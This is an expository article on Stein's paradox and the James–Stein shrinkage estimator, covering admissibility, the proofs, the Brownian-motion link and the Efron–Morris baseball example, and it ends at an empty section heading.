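# Stein's paradox: why shrinkage beats the sample mean in three or more dimensions

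## What it means for one estimator to beat another

Stein's paradox is a theorem in mathematical statistics about estimating several unknown averages at once. The obvious method is to estimate each average by its measurement, or by the mean of its measurements if there are several. The statistician Charles Stein proved in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal Distribution* (1956) that with three or more averages, another method has a smaller total squared error on average, whatever the true values are. No such method exists for one or two averages.

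The better method lets the measurement of each quantity affect the estimates of all the others. This would be unsurprising for related quantities, such as the heights of siblings, but the theorem does not require the quantities to be related. It also applies to rainfall in Lima, the wheat yield of a Kansas farm and the mass of a star. The result is called a paradox because it conflicts with intuition, not because the mathematics contains a contradiction. Seeing where intuition goes wrong requires a precise definition of "smaller on average, whatever the true values".

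### The model

A statistician wants to estimate a list of p unknown numbers, θ = (θ₁, …, θₚ), from one observation of each, X = (X₁, …, Xₚ). Each observation equals the true value plus a random error. The errors are independent and follow the normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1, so an observation lands within one unit of the true value about 68% of the time and within two units about 95% of the time. An estimator is any rule that turns X into a list of estimates. The usual estimator leaves X unchanged.

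The assumption of one observation per quantity, with variance 1, also covers repeated measurements with a known variance. Suppose there are n independent, normally distributed measurements of each quantity, all with the same known variance σ². Their average is normally distributed around the true value, with variance σ²/n. Ronald Fisher pointed out in 1925 that this average contains all the sample's information about the mean, because the distribution of the individual measurements' scatter around it does not depend on the mean. Efron (1978), in *Controversies in the Foundations of Statistics*, remarks that Gauss and Laplace both missed this principle. The statistician can therefore keep only the average and divide it by σ/√n to get an observation with variance 1.

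Take an IQ score with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. A score of 160 becomes 160/7.5, or about 21.3, and whatever estimate comes out at the end gets multiplied by 7.5 again. If all p quantities have the same variance, this rescaling multiplies every squared error by the same constant, and any comparison between two estimators survives it. (If the variances differ, the rescaled problem is one in which each squared error counts in proportion to the precision of its measurement. Stein's proof covers that version too.)

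### Bias, variance and risk

An estimator of a single quantity θ (the case p = 1) can err because its estimates are wrong on average or because they vary from sample to sample. Bias, the average estimate over repeated samples minus θ, measures the first kind of error. Variance, the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average, measures the second. The squared error on a given sample is the squared difference between the estimate and θ, and the risk is the average squared error over repeated samples, with θ held fixed.

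These quantities fit together neatly. Let d be the estimate and m its average over repeated samples. Then d − θ = (d − m) + (m − θ). Square both sides and take the average: the cross term drops out, because d − m averages to zero, and what remains is

risk = variance + bias².

The usual estimator, X, has bias 0 and variance 1, so its risk is 1 for every θ. The estimator X/2 has mean θ/2, so its bias is −θ/2. Halving X cuts the variance to 1/4, so the risk of X/2 is 1/4 + θ²/4, which is below 1 exactly when θ² is below 3. A third rule is to ignore the data and always guess 0. Its variance is 0 and its bias is −θ, so its risk is θ².

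| True value θ | Risk of X | Risk of X/2 | Risk of always guessing 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| √3 ≈ 1.73 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.5 | 9 |
| 5 | 1 | 6.5 | 25 |

A biased rule can thus have lower risk than an unbiased one if it adds a little bias but greatly reduces variance. This is not paradoxical, because halving the unbiased estimate lowers the risk when θ is near zero but raises it greatly when θ is far from zero, and someone who does not know θ does not know which case applies.

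### Dominance and admissibility

One estimator dominates another if its risk is never higher, for any θ, and is lower for at least one θ. An estimator is admissible if no other estimator dominates it, and inadmissible otherwise. In the table, neither X nor X/2 dominates the other, since their risks cross at θ² = 3. Vassend, Sober and Fitelson plot the same comparison in *The Philosophical Significance of Stein’s Paradox* and add the sample median (the middle value). The median's risk is also the same for every θ, but it is higher than the sample mean's. For normal data, the mean therefore dominates the median, so the median is inadmissible.

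As Vassend and colleagues put it, "Inadmissibility is bad but admissibility isn't anything special." Even always guessing 0 is admissible. A rule that dominated it would need zero risk at θ = 0, so it would have to guess 0 with probability one when θ is 0. But a normal observation can fall in any interval whatever θ is, so a rule that guesses 0 with probability one when θ = 0 does so for every θ. It is therefore the same rule and can't have lower risk anywhere. The same argument works for always guessing 7.

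Inadmissibility is a definite fault. Someone who defends X/2 against X can say that θ is probably small, but no belief about θ helps defend an inadmissible rule against a rule that dominates it, because the inadmissible rule does not have lower expected error at any value of θ or on average over any mixture of values. This criticism assumes that estimators should be judged by risk, which not everyone accepts. The econometrician Aris Spanos, whose objection Vassend and colleagues discuss, rejects this criterion because it can rank a biased estimator above an unbiased one. A statistician may also reasonably keep an inadmissible rule if the improvement is tiny or awkward to compute.

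With several quantities, the loss is the total squared error, which is the sum of the p squared differences between estimate and truth. The usual estimator has a risk of 1 for each quantity, so its total risk is p for every θ. A rule dominates it if the rule's total risk is at most p for every θ and less than p for some θ. Halving the usual estimates still doesn't achieve this, because the resulting risk is p/4 plus a quarter of the sum of the squared θs, which exceeds p once the true values are far enough from zero. Multiplying by 0.99, or by any other fixed fraction, fails for the same reason.

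Unlike a rule for a single quantity, a rule for several quantities can do worse on θ₁ as long as it makes up the loss on θ₂ and θ₃.

### Why the usual estimator looked unbeatable

Before 1956, the case for reporting X as it stands was about as strong as any in statistics. *Reversing the Stein Effect* (Perlman and Chaudhuri, 2012) lists the reasons. X is the maximum likelihood estimate, meaning that no other value of θ would have made the observed data more probable. It is also minimax, meaning that no estimator has a lower worst-case risk.

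The sample mean also has the lowest risk of all unbiased rules. Gauss showed this for rules that are linear in the data, and in the 1940s Harald Cramér in Sweden and C. R. Rao in India separately removed the restriction to linear rules. Unbiasedness is not essential, as X/2 has already shown, but Efron notes that it appeals to people as a guarantee that the statistician is not slanting the estimate toward some favoured value.

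It also seems that if every observation goes up by some amount, the estimates should go up by the same amount. The estimator X/2 violates this. If the observation is 20 degrees Celsius, the estimate is 10 degrees Celsius. In kelvin, the same observation is 293.15, and half of that is about 146.6 kelvin, or roughly −127 degrees Celsius, so the estimate depends on where the scale has its zero.

If an estimator must shift with the data, then in the one-observation model it must have the form X + c, where c is a fixed list of numbers. Its risk is p plus the sum of the squares of those numbers, so the best choice is c = 0, which gives the usual estimator.

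An estimator may be the best unbiased rule, or the best rule that shifts with the data, and still be dominated by a rule outside those classes. Only a proof of admissibility excludes that possibility. Abraham Wald, the founder of statistical decision theory, tried to give one in 1939 for a broad class of one-dimensional problems. In *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, James and Stein later judged his attempt unconvincing because he had swapped the order of two integrals without checking that he could.

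Sound proofs for one normal mean arrived in 1951, several at once. Hodges and Lehmann, in *Some Applications of the Cramér-Rao Inequality*, gave one that is short enough to sketch. Let b(θ) be the bias of some rival rule and b′(θ) the rate at which that bias changes with θ. The Cramér–Rao inequality puts a floor under the rival's variance, and hence under its risk:

risk ≥ b(θ)² + (1 + b′(θ))².

A rival that never does worse than X must keep the right-hand side at or below 1 for every θ. So b stays between −1 and 1, and b′ is never positive, which means the bias never rises as θ grows. Because b is also bounded, it must flatten out at both ends. There b′ is close to 0, so the second term is close to 1 and b must be close to 0. The bias therefore tends to 0 at both ends and never rises in between, so it must be 0 everywhere. This makes the rival unbiased, so it can't beat X, which is the best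 unbiased rule.

Blyth (1951), in *On Minimax Statistical Decision Procedures and their Admissibility*, proved admissibility by a different method, which also covered other measures of error. Meyer Girshick and Leonard Savage published a proof in the same year.

The observations are independent, so X₂ carries no information about θ₁. It seemed that if nothing beats X₁ as an estimate of θ₁, and nothing beats X₂ as an estimate of θ₂, then nothing could beat the pair, or a list of fifty such estimates. *A Geometrical Explanation of Stein Shrinkage* (Brown and Zhao, 2012) reports that statisticians firmly conjectured that the usual estimator was admissible for every p.

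Stein had shared this belief, and he knew decision theory well, having studied with Wald. In the late 1940s he shared an office at Berkeley with Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann, who both first learned Wald's decision theory from him, as Lehmann (1993) recalls in *Mentors and Early Collaborators*. In the 1956 paper, Stein thanks John Tukey and Herbert Robbins, who "helped break down my conviction that the usual procedure must be admissible". He also cites Robbins's 1951 work on treating many separate decision problems as one compound problem. Lehmann later told Brown and Zhao that he was "stunned with disbelief" when Stein told him the result.

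### The theorem

Let X₁ to Xₚ be independent normal observations with unknown means θ₁ to θₚ and variance 1, and let the loss be the total squared error. Then the usual estimator is admissible when p is 1 or 2, and inadmissible when p is 3 or more.

An estimator is inadmissible if some rival is never worse and is better for at least one θ. When p is 3 or more, some estimators beat the sample mean at every θ, with risk strictly below p. Stein's paper gave a family of such estimators, and in 1961 James and Stein supplied the simple formula now in general use, (1 − (p − 2)/||X||²)X, where ||X||² is the sum of the squared observations.

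The argument from independence fails because smaller errors in some quantities can offset larger errors in others. X₂ and X₃ are no help to someone who wants to estimate θ₁ alone. Stein makes this point himself, and adds that any gain in the total must therefore come with a deterioration for some components. The theorem guarantees a lower expected sum of squared errors, but not an improvement in each estimate.

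An admissible estimator for three or more means also has to give up symmetry. The usual estimator is the best of the rules that shift with the data, but it is inadmissible here, so every admissible estimator must break that symmetry and in some way single out a point on the scale. Stein wrote that this "involves an arbitrary choice".

The theorem also doesn't count against the sample mean as an estimate of a single quantity. Vassend and colleagues illustrate this with average heights. The sample mean is admissible for estimating the average height in the United States, Norway or Japan separately, but inadmissible for estimating all three together when only the total squared error matters.

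Risk is an average over samples, so a dominating rule can still do worse on a particular sample. Suppose the true values are 2, 2 and 2, and the observations are 1, 1 and 1. The usual estimator has a total squared error of 3. The 1961 formula multiplies each observation by 2/3, which moves all three estimates further from the truth and raises the total to about 5.3. The statistician does not know θ, so cannot tell that the formula has done worse on this sample.

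## The James–Stein estimator and why three is the threshold

### Observations tend to lie too far out

θ and X are points in p-dimensional space. The squared distance of X from zero is ||X||², and its average over repeated samples is ||θ||² + p, because each of the p errors adds 1 on average. X therefore tends to lie farther from zero than θ does. Stein began his argument against the usual estimator with this observation.

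With p = 100 and ||θ||² = 100, for example, ||X||² averages 200, with a standard deviation of about 24. The true point θ is 10 units from zero, and the observation X is usually about 14 units away. For X to lie closer to zero than θ does, ||X||² would have to fall about four standard deviations below its average. X also tends to lie farther than θ from any other point the statistician picks before seeing the data.

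So it should help to pull X toward zero. Suppose the statistician multiplies X by a fixed number c. The variance part of the risk becomes c²p and the bias part becomes (1 − c)²||θ||², and their sum is smallest when

c = ||θ||²/(||θ||² + p).

The value of ||θ||² is unknown, but when p is large, ||X||² is close to ||θ||² + p, so the factor (||X||² − p)/||X||² is close to the best c. In the example it is about 1/2, and the risk drops from 100 to about 50. A factor of 0.71 would put the estimate at the correct distance from zero, 10 units, but its risk would be about 59. Shrinking past that distance lowers the risk because the error in X is nearly perpendicular to θ. The point nearest to θ on the line from zero to X is the foot of the perpendicular from θ, and that point is closer to zero than θ is.

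This argument is not a proof. Brown and Zhao point out that, however large p is, some θ are so far from zero that X is closer to zero than θ is almost half the time, and a dominating rule has to work for those θ too. The perpendicular picture also gives the wrong threshold. Brown and Zhao use it to derive the factor 1 − (p − 1)/||X||² for a typical observation, which suggests that shrinkage should already help with two means.

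The picture leaves out the part of the error that points along θ. If that part is positive, X overshoots and the correction should be larger, but ||X||² is also larger, so a rule of this form makes a smaller correction. If it is negative, the rule makes a larger correction when a smaller one would be better. Brown and Zhao account for this by letting the error along θ be +1 or −1 with equal probability, which lowers the best constant from p − 1 to p − 2.

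### The formula

Stein's first estimator was

(1 − b/(a + ||X||²))X,

where a and b are positive constants. He proved that for p ≥ 3 it has lower risk than X at every θ if b is between 0 and 2(p − 2) and a is large enough. The constant a stops the correction from blowing up when X is near zero, and it made his approximations accurate for every θ at once. But the proof did not say how large a had to be, and Stein wrote that his results were not yet in a form suitable for practical use.

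James and Stein removed a and set b to p − 2:

(1 − (p − 2)/||X||²)X.

If X = (1, 2, 3), then ||X||² = 1 + 4 + 9 = 14 and p − 2 = 1, so the shrinkage factor is 13/14 and the estimates are about 0.93, 1.86 and 2.79. If the third observation were 10 instead of 3, ||X||² would be 105 and the factor 104/105, so the first estimate would rise to about 0.99.

### The proof

The short modern proof uses a fact about the normal distribution called Stein's lemma. Let Z be normal with mean θ and variance 1, and let g be a smooth function whose slope g′ has a finite average size. Then

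E[(Z − θ)g(Z)] = E[g′(Z)],

where E means the average over repeated samples. The left side measures how far g(Z) moves together with the error Z − θ, and the lemma equates this with the average slope of g. If g(Z) = Z, for instance, the left side is the variance of Z and the right side is the slope of a straight line, and both are 1.

The lemma follows from integration by parts. If φ is the bell curve centred at θ, its slope at z is −(z − θ)φ(z). The left side of the lemma is the integral of g(z)(z − θ)φ(z), which equals minus the integral of g times this slope. Integration by parts moves the derivative from φ to g and cancels the minus sign. The boundary terms vanish because φ falls to zero very fast.

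Now take the rule (1 − b/||X||²)X, with b still to be chosen. Its total squared error is

||X − θ||² − 2b Σ(Xᵢ − θᵢ)Xᵢ/||X||² + b²/||X||².

The first term averages p, the risk of the usual estimator. The middle term contains the unknown θᵢ, and the lemma gets rid of them. Hold all the observations except Xᵢ fixed and let g be Xᵢ/||X||². Its slope with respect to Xᵢ is

1/||X||² − 2Xᵢ²/||X||⁴.

Adding these slopes over all p observations gives p/||X||² − 2||X||²/||X||⁴, which is (p − 2)/||X||². So the risk is

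p − [2b(p − 2) − b²] E(1/||X||²).

For p ≥ 3, the average of 1/||X||² is finite and positive. The bracket is positive whenever b is between 0 and 2(p − 2), so every such rule has risk below p at every θ. The bracket is largest at b = p − 2, where it equals (p − 2)², so the James–Stein estimator, which uses this b, has the lowest risk in the family at every θ.

Stein (1981), in *Estimation of the Mean of a Multivariate Normal Distribution*, used the same approach to get an unbiased estimate of the risk of an arbitrary estimator. For the James–Stein estimator, this estimate is p − (p − 2)²/||X||², which the statistician can compute without knowing θ. With X = (1, 2, 3), it is 3 − 1/14, or about 2.93.

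### How much the rule gains

The 1961 proof reached the same risk by a longer route. James and Stein used the fact that ||X||² has the same distribution as the result of a two-stage draw: first draw a whole number K from a Poisson distribution with mean ||θ||²/2, then add up p + 2K squared standard normal variables. The average of 1/||X||² is then the average of 1/(p − 2 + 2K), and the risk is

p − (p − 2)² E[1/(p − 2 + 2K)].

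When θ = 0, K is always 0 and the risk is p − (p − 2) = 2, whether there are three means or three hundred. The formula gives these values:

| Squared distance of θ from zero | James–Stein risk, p = 3 (usual: 3) | James–Stein risk, p = 10 (usual: 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2.68 | 4.38 |
| 10 | 2.88 | 6.21 |
| 100 | 2.99 | 9.40 |

The risk approaches p as θ moves away from zero but always stays below p. When ||θ|| is large, the saving is about (p − 2)²/||θ||². Stein had already shown in 1956 that no rule that rescales X by a factor depending only on the length of X can sustain a larger saving as ||θ|| grows.

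Little is left to gain near zero either. James and Stein split the error of their estimator into a part along X and a part perpendicular to X. The perpendicular part is the same for every rule that only rescales X. The part along X has an average square of at most 2, so no other rule of this kind can lower the average squared error by more than a further 2, however many means there are.

### Why two means are not enough

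At p = 2, the term 2b(p − 2) is zero, leaving only the term by which shrinking increases the risk. That term is infinite because in the plane 1/||X||² gets large too often to have a finite average. The factor p − 2 comes from adding up the slopes of the correction X/||X||² in each direction. Each of the p − 1 directions perpendicular to X contributes +1/||X||², and the direction along X contributes −1/||X||². In the plane there is only one perpendicular direction, so the two contributions cancel.

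That only rules out one family of estimators. To show that nothing dominates X at p = 2, Stein first reduced the problem to rules that rescale X by a factor depending on its length. If some rule dominates X, then so does the rule that rotates the data, applies the original rule and rotates the answer back, because rotation doesn't change the problem. Averaging these answers over all rotations gives a rescaling rule. This rule also dominates X, because the squared error of an average is never more than the average of the squared errors.

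The bias of such a rule points along θ. Write it as −(ψ(t)/t)θ, where t = ||θ||² and ψ is an unknown function. Stein then applied the many-variable version of the Cramér–Rao inequality, the tool that Hodges and Lehmann had used for a single mean. If the rule's risk never exceeds 2, the inequality requires

4tψ′(t) ≥ ψ(t)².

So ψ never decreases. Suppose it is positive at some t₀. Dividing by 4tψ² and integrating from t₀ to a larger t₁ gives

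1/ψ(t₀) − 1/ψ(t₁) ≥ ¼ log(t₁/t₀).

The left side can't exceed 1/ψ(t₀), but the logarithm grows without limit as t₁ increases, which is a contradiction. If ψ is negative somewhere, integrating toward t = 0 gives the same contradiction. So ψ is zero everywhere, the rule is unbiased, and it can't beat X.

With more than two means, the right side of the inequality becomes ψ² − 2(p − 2)ψ. Any constant ψ between 0 and 2(p − 2) satisfies it, so the contradiction disappears. This is the same range as for b in the dominance proof.

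### The link to random walks

Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk, is the path of a particle that moves at random without preferring any direction. Its behavior also changes between two dimensions and three. In one or two dimensions, the particle is certain to return to within one unit of zero, wherever it starts, but in three or more it may never return. Brown (1971) proved in *Admissible Estimators, Recurrent Diffusions, and Insoluble Boundary Value Problems* that this change is closely connected to Stein's threshold.

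The argument, set out by Johnstone (2019) in *Larry Brown's Work on Admissibility*, starts from prior weights on the possible values of θ. The usual estimator, X, is what Bayes' rule gives if every θ has equal weight, but the total weight is then infinite. Weights with a finite total can only be nearly equal around zero and must taper off farther out. For each such set of weights, some rule has the lowest possible average risk, and X's is slightly higher. If tapering can make this excess as small as one likes while the weight near zero stays at 1 or more, then X is admissible. A rule that dominated X would lower the average risk by at least some fixed amount, so once the excess was smaller than that amount, the rule's average risk would be below the lowest possible, which is a contradiction. Blyth used this idea in his 1951 proof for one mean.

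Brown showed that the excess is four times the integral, over all of space, of the squared slope of a function that is at least 1 within one unit of the origin and falls to 0 far away. If the function has to reach 0 at distance n, the smallest possible integral in the plane is 2π/log n, which approaches 0 as n grows. In three dimensions it is 4π/(1 − 1/n), which is always more than 4π. A gentler slope cannot bring the integral close to 0 there because it has to extend over so much more volume.

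The minimizing function's value at a point is the probability that Brownian motion starting there comes within one unit of zero before it gets n units away from zero. From a starting distance of 2 in the plane, this probability is about 0.90 for n = 1,000 and approaches 1 as n grows. In three dimensions it approaches 1/2. The same calculation determines both whether the particle is certain to return and whether X is admissible.

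Brown's theorem also covers other estimators. For each one, the particle drifts at every point by the correction the estimator would make there. The estimator is inadmissible if the particle may escape for good, and admissible if the particle always returns and the corrections are bounded. The usual estimator makes no correction, so in three dimensions there is no drift to bring the particle back. A shrinkage rule pulls it toward the target, and a strong enough pull makes its return certain.

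It can be hard to tell whether a particular drift is strong enough. Brown gave two simple tests and noted that sometimes neither is conclusive. In *Beyond Brown's radial tests*, Roshka (2026) builds a three-dimensional example of this kind and uses a test from geometry to show that the particle can escape, so the estimator is inadmissible. In *Markov Chain Conditions for Admissibility in Estimation Problems with Quadratic Loss*, Eaton uses a random process that moves in discrete steps to give a new proof of admissibility in one and two dimensions that does not require normal data.

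### Improving on the James–Stein estimator

The James–Stein factor is negative when ||X||² is less than p − 2. With X = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the factor is −1/3, so three positive observations become estimates of about −0.17. The positive-part rule replaces a negative factor with zero. Among observations of a given length, more point toward θ than away from it, so reversing the sign of X does worse on average than estimating zero. The positive-part rule therefore dominates the James–Stein estimator, so the James–Stein estimator is itself inadmissible. For p = 3 and θ = 0, the factor is negative in about one in five samples, and the correction lowers the risk from 2 to about 1.60.

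The positive-part rule is also inadmissible. Brown proved that every admissible rule comes from Bayes' rule with some set of prior weights, and the normal errors make any such rule smooth. The positive-part rule has a kink where its shrinkage factor reaches zero, so it can't be admissible. Finding a better rule is hard, however. Johnstone reports that Stein's unbiased estimate of risk, which gives a quick proof that X is inadmissible, can't be used to find an improvement here.

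Some rules that dominate X are themselves admissible. In 1971, William Strawderman found a family of them for p ≥ 5 by applying Bayes' rule to priors with finite total weight. *Proper Bayes Minimax Estimators of the Multivariate Normal Mean Vector* (Strawderman, 1973) extends this result to data with unknown variance. *Minimax Estimators of the Mean of a Multivariate Normal Distribution* (Bock, 1975) gives, for every p ≥ 3, admissible rules whose risk never exceeds that of X, including cases where the observations have different known variances or are correlated.

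Checking that a given prior leads to such a rule is easier than constructing the prior. In *Constructing Bayes Minimax Estimators via Integral Transformations*, Fourdrinier, Strawderman and Wells (2025) start from a condition that guarantees dominance and work backwards to the prior. One of their main examples produces a prior with infinite total weight, and they could not find a version with finite weight.

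### Other data and other losses

The theorem still holds when the variance is unknown, provided the statistician has a separate estimate of it. If that estimate is based on n degrees of freedom (roughly, n independent squared deviations), James and Stein showed that a modified formula keeps n/(n + 2) of the saving, so ten degrees of freedom preserve about 83% of it. Stein proved that without such an estimate, and with only one observation of each quantity, the usual estimator is admissible for every p.

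The errors need not be normal either. James and Stein stated, without proof, that a version of the 1956 rule beats X for three or more means whenever the errors are uncorrelated and have finite fourth moments, which excludes distributions that produce extreme values too often. They also answered critics who suspected that the result came from squared error, which penalises large misses without limit. Shrinkage still beat X when they replaced the total squared error with a function of it that rises ever more slowly, though the constants a and b then depend on the function.

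Brown (1966), in *On the Admissibility of Invariant Estimators of One or More Location Parameters*, proved a more general theorem that covers many error distributions and convex losses, including the sum of absolute errors. The threshold can still change if the weight given to an error depends on the true value. Johnstone describes a later result of Brown's for a weighted average of squared errors, with weights (1 + θᵢ²)^(r/2). When r is below 1, X is inadmissible if p is above (2 − r)/(1 − r) and admissible if p is below it. Setting r = 0 gives the usual threshold. With r = 0.6, X is admissible for three means and inadmissible for four. With r = 1 or more, it is admissible for any number of means.

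A rule that beats X must also be built for a particular loss. Brown and Jiunn Hwang proved in 1989 that, for any p, no rule improves on X for every loss that rises with the total squared error. One such loss is 1 when the total squared error exceeds some cutoff and 0 otherwise. So for any shrinkage rule, there are true values and a cutoff for which the rule's total squared error exceeds the cutoff more often than X's does.

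Stein warned in 1956 that "little or no improvement" might be possible if the loss is the largest single error among the p estimates. Brown's 1966 theorem covers this loss, so some improvement is possible for three or more means. But the proof uses an estimator that shrinks very slightly, with a small b and a large a, and it does not guarantee a gain large enough to matter in practice.

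## Shrinkage as a prior learned from the data

The dominance proof treats θ as a fixed list of true values and assumes nothing about where they came from. If we add an assumption about their origin, we can derive the James–Stein formula by ordinary Bayesian reasoning, except that one number is missing and we estimate it from the data.

### From Bayes' rule to the James–Stein formula

Suppose the true values come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ². This is a prior distribution, a description of the θs before anyone has seen X. Each observation is then a true value with variance τ² plus an independent error with variance 1, so its own variance is 1 + τ². The true values account for a fraction τ²/(1 + τ²) of that variance, and Bayes' rule keeps exactly this fraction of each observation. The estimate is

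(1 − 1/(1 + τ²))X.

When τ² = 1, half the variance of the observations is error, and the rule halves each observation. When τ² = 9, only a tenth of the variance is error, and the rule shrinks each observation by a tenth.

A statistician who doesn't know τ² can estimate it, because the spread of the observations depends on it. Dividing them all by √(1 + τ²) leaves p standard normal variables. The reciprocal of the sum of their squares averages 1/(p − 2) if p is 3 or more. Therefore

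E[(p − 2)/||X||²] = 1/(1 + τ²),

where E now averages over the draw of θ as well as over the errors. This makes (p − 2)/||X||² an unbiased estimate of the one unknown term in the Bayes estimate, and substituting it gives the James–Stein estimator. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, set out this derivation. It also accounts for the positive-part rule: 1/(1 + τ²) can't exceed 1, so it makes sense to cut any larger estimate back to 1, which turns a negative shrinkage factor into zero.

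This approach is called empirical Bayes. Robbins reserved the term for problems with a genuine prior to estimate. According to *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, Efron and Morris "hijacked" it for rules like this one, where the prior may be only a device for finding a formula.

Not knowing τ² adds little to the risk. Averaged over the prior, the risk is p for the usual estimator and pτ²/(1 + τ²) for the Bayes estimate. The James–Stein estimator adds 2/(1 + τ²) to the Bayes risk, which is at most 2 however many means there are. For ten means and τ² = 1, the three risks are 10, 5 and 6. The James–Stein risk also never exceeds p, whereas the risk from using a fixed factor based on a wrong guess at τ² can grow without limit.

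### Shrinking toward the grand mean

A prior centred on zero is a poor description of heights or exam scores. In the discussion of a 1962 paper by Stein, the Bayesian statistician Dennis Lindley suggested shrinking toward the grand mean instead. Let the prior have an unknown mean μ. The Bayes estimate then moves each observation toward μ, and the grand mean, X̄, is an unbiased estimate of μ. Write V for the sum of the squared deviations Xᵢ − X̄. By the same argument as before, (p − 3)/V is an unbiased estimate of 1/(1 + τ²), and the rule becomes

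X̄ + (1 − (p − 3)/V)(Xᵢ − X̄).

Lindley's rule keeps X̄ unchanged and applies the James–Stein formula to the deviations from it. The p deviations always add up to zero, so they vary in only p − 1 dimensions, and the constant drops from p − 2 to p − 3. For the rule to dominate the usual estimator, p − 1 must be at least 3, so there must be four or more means. If all the true values are equal, its risk is 3, whatever their common value. Adding 273.15 to every observation also adds 273.15 to every estimate, so switching from Celsius to kelvin no longer matters.

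The target can also be a fitted line. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* describes 157 healthy volunteers whose kidney scores fall with age, so a sensible target for each volunteer is the least-squares line's value at their age. Because a line has a slope as well as an intercept, the constant drops again, to p − 4. The only 55-year-old volunteer scored −0.01, while the line gives −1.46. If the errors have variance 1, the rule keeps about 70% of the gap between the score and the line, for an estimate of about −0.45.

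### Eighteen baseball players

Carl Morris told Albert in *Interview with Carl Morris* that few statisticians understood Stein's estimator in 1970. Morris and Bradley Efron wanted a convincing example with real data, and baseball offered one in which something close to the true values would eventually be known. A batting average is a player's hits divided by official at-bats. A statistician can estimate players' abilities from their first few weeks and then compare the estimates with their averages over the rest of the season.

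Efron and Morris used 18 major-league players with exactly 45 at-bats each at the start of the 1970 season. Forty-five at-bats were enough for the normal approximation to work and left most of the season to predict. Equal numbers of at-bats also gave the equal variances the formula requires. They deliberately included Roberto Clemente, an unusually good hitter, because shrinkage should have more difficulty when one true value is extreme. He had reached 45 at-bats by April 26. The other 17 were all the players the *New York Times* listed with 45 at-bats on that day or on May 3.

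The variance of a batting average depends on the player's true chance of a hit. To remove this dependence, Efron and Morris transformed each average y into

X = √45 arcsin(2y − 1).

For true averages between .150 and .850, the standard deviation of X is within 0.036 of 1. The transformed averages had a grand mean of −3.275, and (p − 3)/V was 0.791, so the rule moved each player's transformed average 79% of the way to the grand mean. The corresponding estimate of τ was 0.514, so the players' abilities seemed to vary about half as much as the luck in 45 at-bats.

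Efron and Morris then compared both sets of estimates with the players' averages over the rest of the season, transformed in the same way. The raw averages had a total squared error of 17.56, and the shrunken estimates 5.01, a ratio of 3.50. Shrinkage came closer for 15 of the 18 players. The rest-of-season averages contain some luck too, which adds the same amount to the expected error of both methods, so the ratio tends to understate the advantage of shrinkage.

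The theory predicts results of about this size. If the rest-of-season averages are the true values, the raw averages have a risk of 18. The risk of Lindley's rule is at most

p − (p − 3)²/(p − 3 + Σ(θᵢ − θ̄)²),

where θ̄ is the average of the true values. For these players the sum is about 5.7, which puts the bound at about 7.1. The observed 5.01 was therefore somewhat better than the guarantee.

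Two years later, Efron and Morris presented a simpler version to general readers in *Stein's Paradox in Statistics* (Scientific American, 1977). It leaves out the transformation and estimates each player's ability as .265 + .212(y − .265), where .265 is the grand mean.

| Player | First 45 at-bats | Shrunken estimate | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .294 | .346 |
| F. Robinson | .378 | .289 | .298 |
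| F. Howard | .356 | .285 | .276 |
| Johnstone | .333 | .280 | .222 |
| Berry | .311 | .275 | .273 |
| Spencer | .311 | .275 | .270 |
| Kessinger | .289 | .270 | .263 |
| L. Alvarado | .267 | .266 | .210 |
| Santo | .244 | .261 | .269 |
| Swoboda | .244 | .261 | .230 |
| Unser | .222 | .256 | .264 |
| Williams | .222 | .256 | .256 |
| Scott | .222 | .256 | .303 |
| Petrocelli | .222 | .256 | .264 |
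| E. Rodriguez | .222 | .256 | .226 |
| Campaneris | .200 | .252 | .286 |
| Munson | .178 | .247 | .316 |
| Alvis | .156 | .242 | .200 |

Albert (2024) reports in *Contributions of Carl Morris in sports analytics, a memorium* that the totals on this scale are 0.077 for the raw averages and 0.022 for the shrunken ones. Clemente's shrunken estimate now misses by .052, compared with .054 for his raw average, so shrinkage is closer for 16 players and worse only for Swoboda and Rodriguez.

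### Tukey's ten percent

In 1975, almost twenty years after Stein's result, Efron and Morris noted that the expected rush of applications had not happened. One reason was a belief that the gains were not worth the trouble. At a 1972 meeting of the American Statistical Association in Montreal, John Tukey said that the gains would not exceed ten percent in practice. In the baseball data, shrinkage removed 71% of the error. The example made a decision-theory theorem look like a usable method, and Albert calls the 18 averages one of the most famous small data sets in statistics.

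Tukey's figure can still be right for other data. Under the normal prior, Lindley's rule lowers the average risk by a fraction (p − 3)/(p(1 + τ²)). With 18 players and τ = 0.514, the reduction is 66%. It falls to 10% when the true values vary about 2.7 times as much as the errors, which for these players would take about 1,250 at-bats each, or more than two full seasons. The gains are large when the measurements are noisy compared with the differences between the things measured. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Variance*, apply the same logic to reinforcement learning, pulling the average reward for each prompt toward the average for the batch. Their formula differs from James and Stein's and doesn't have the same guarantee.

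The baseball example was favourable in this respect because all 18 were major-league players, so a statistician could reasonably have expected their abilities to cluster before seeing any data. Guessing the grand mean for every player would have given a total squared error of about 5.7 on the transformed scale. Most of the improvement came from discarding noise, and using the players' own records reduced the error by only a further 0.7.

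A single data set can't confirm or refute the theorem, which has a proof and concerns risk, an average over samples. The example does bear on whether large gains ever occur outside a textbook. Efron and Morris wrote that this example and the other two in their paper, a disease survey and a computer simulation, were the first and only ones they considered, which makes it less likely that they picked a lucky case.

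The survey measured rates of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. The sample sizes differed, so each city needed its own shrinkage factor, A/(A + D), where A is the estimated variance of the true rates and D is the variance of that city's measurement. The lowest measured rate, −0.665 relative to expectation, was also one of the noisiest, so shrinkage moved it to −0.140. A city with a more precise measurement moved only from −0.296 to −0.225 and ended up lowest. If the variances were equal and the shrinkage factor positive, the cities would stay in the same order.

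### A full season

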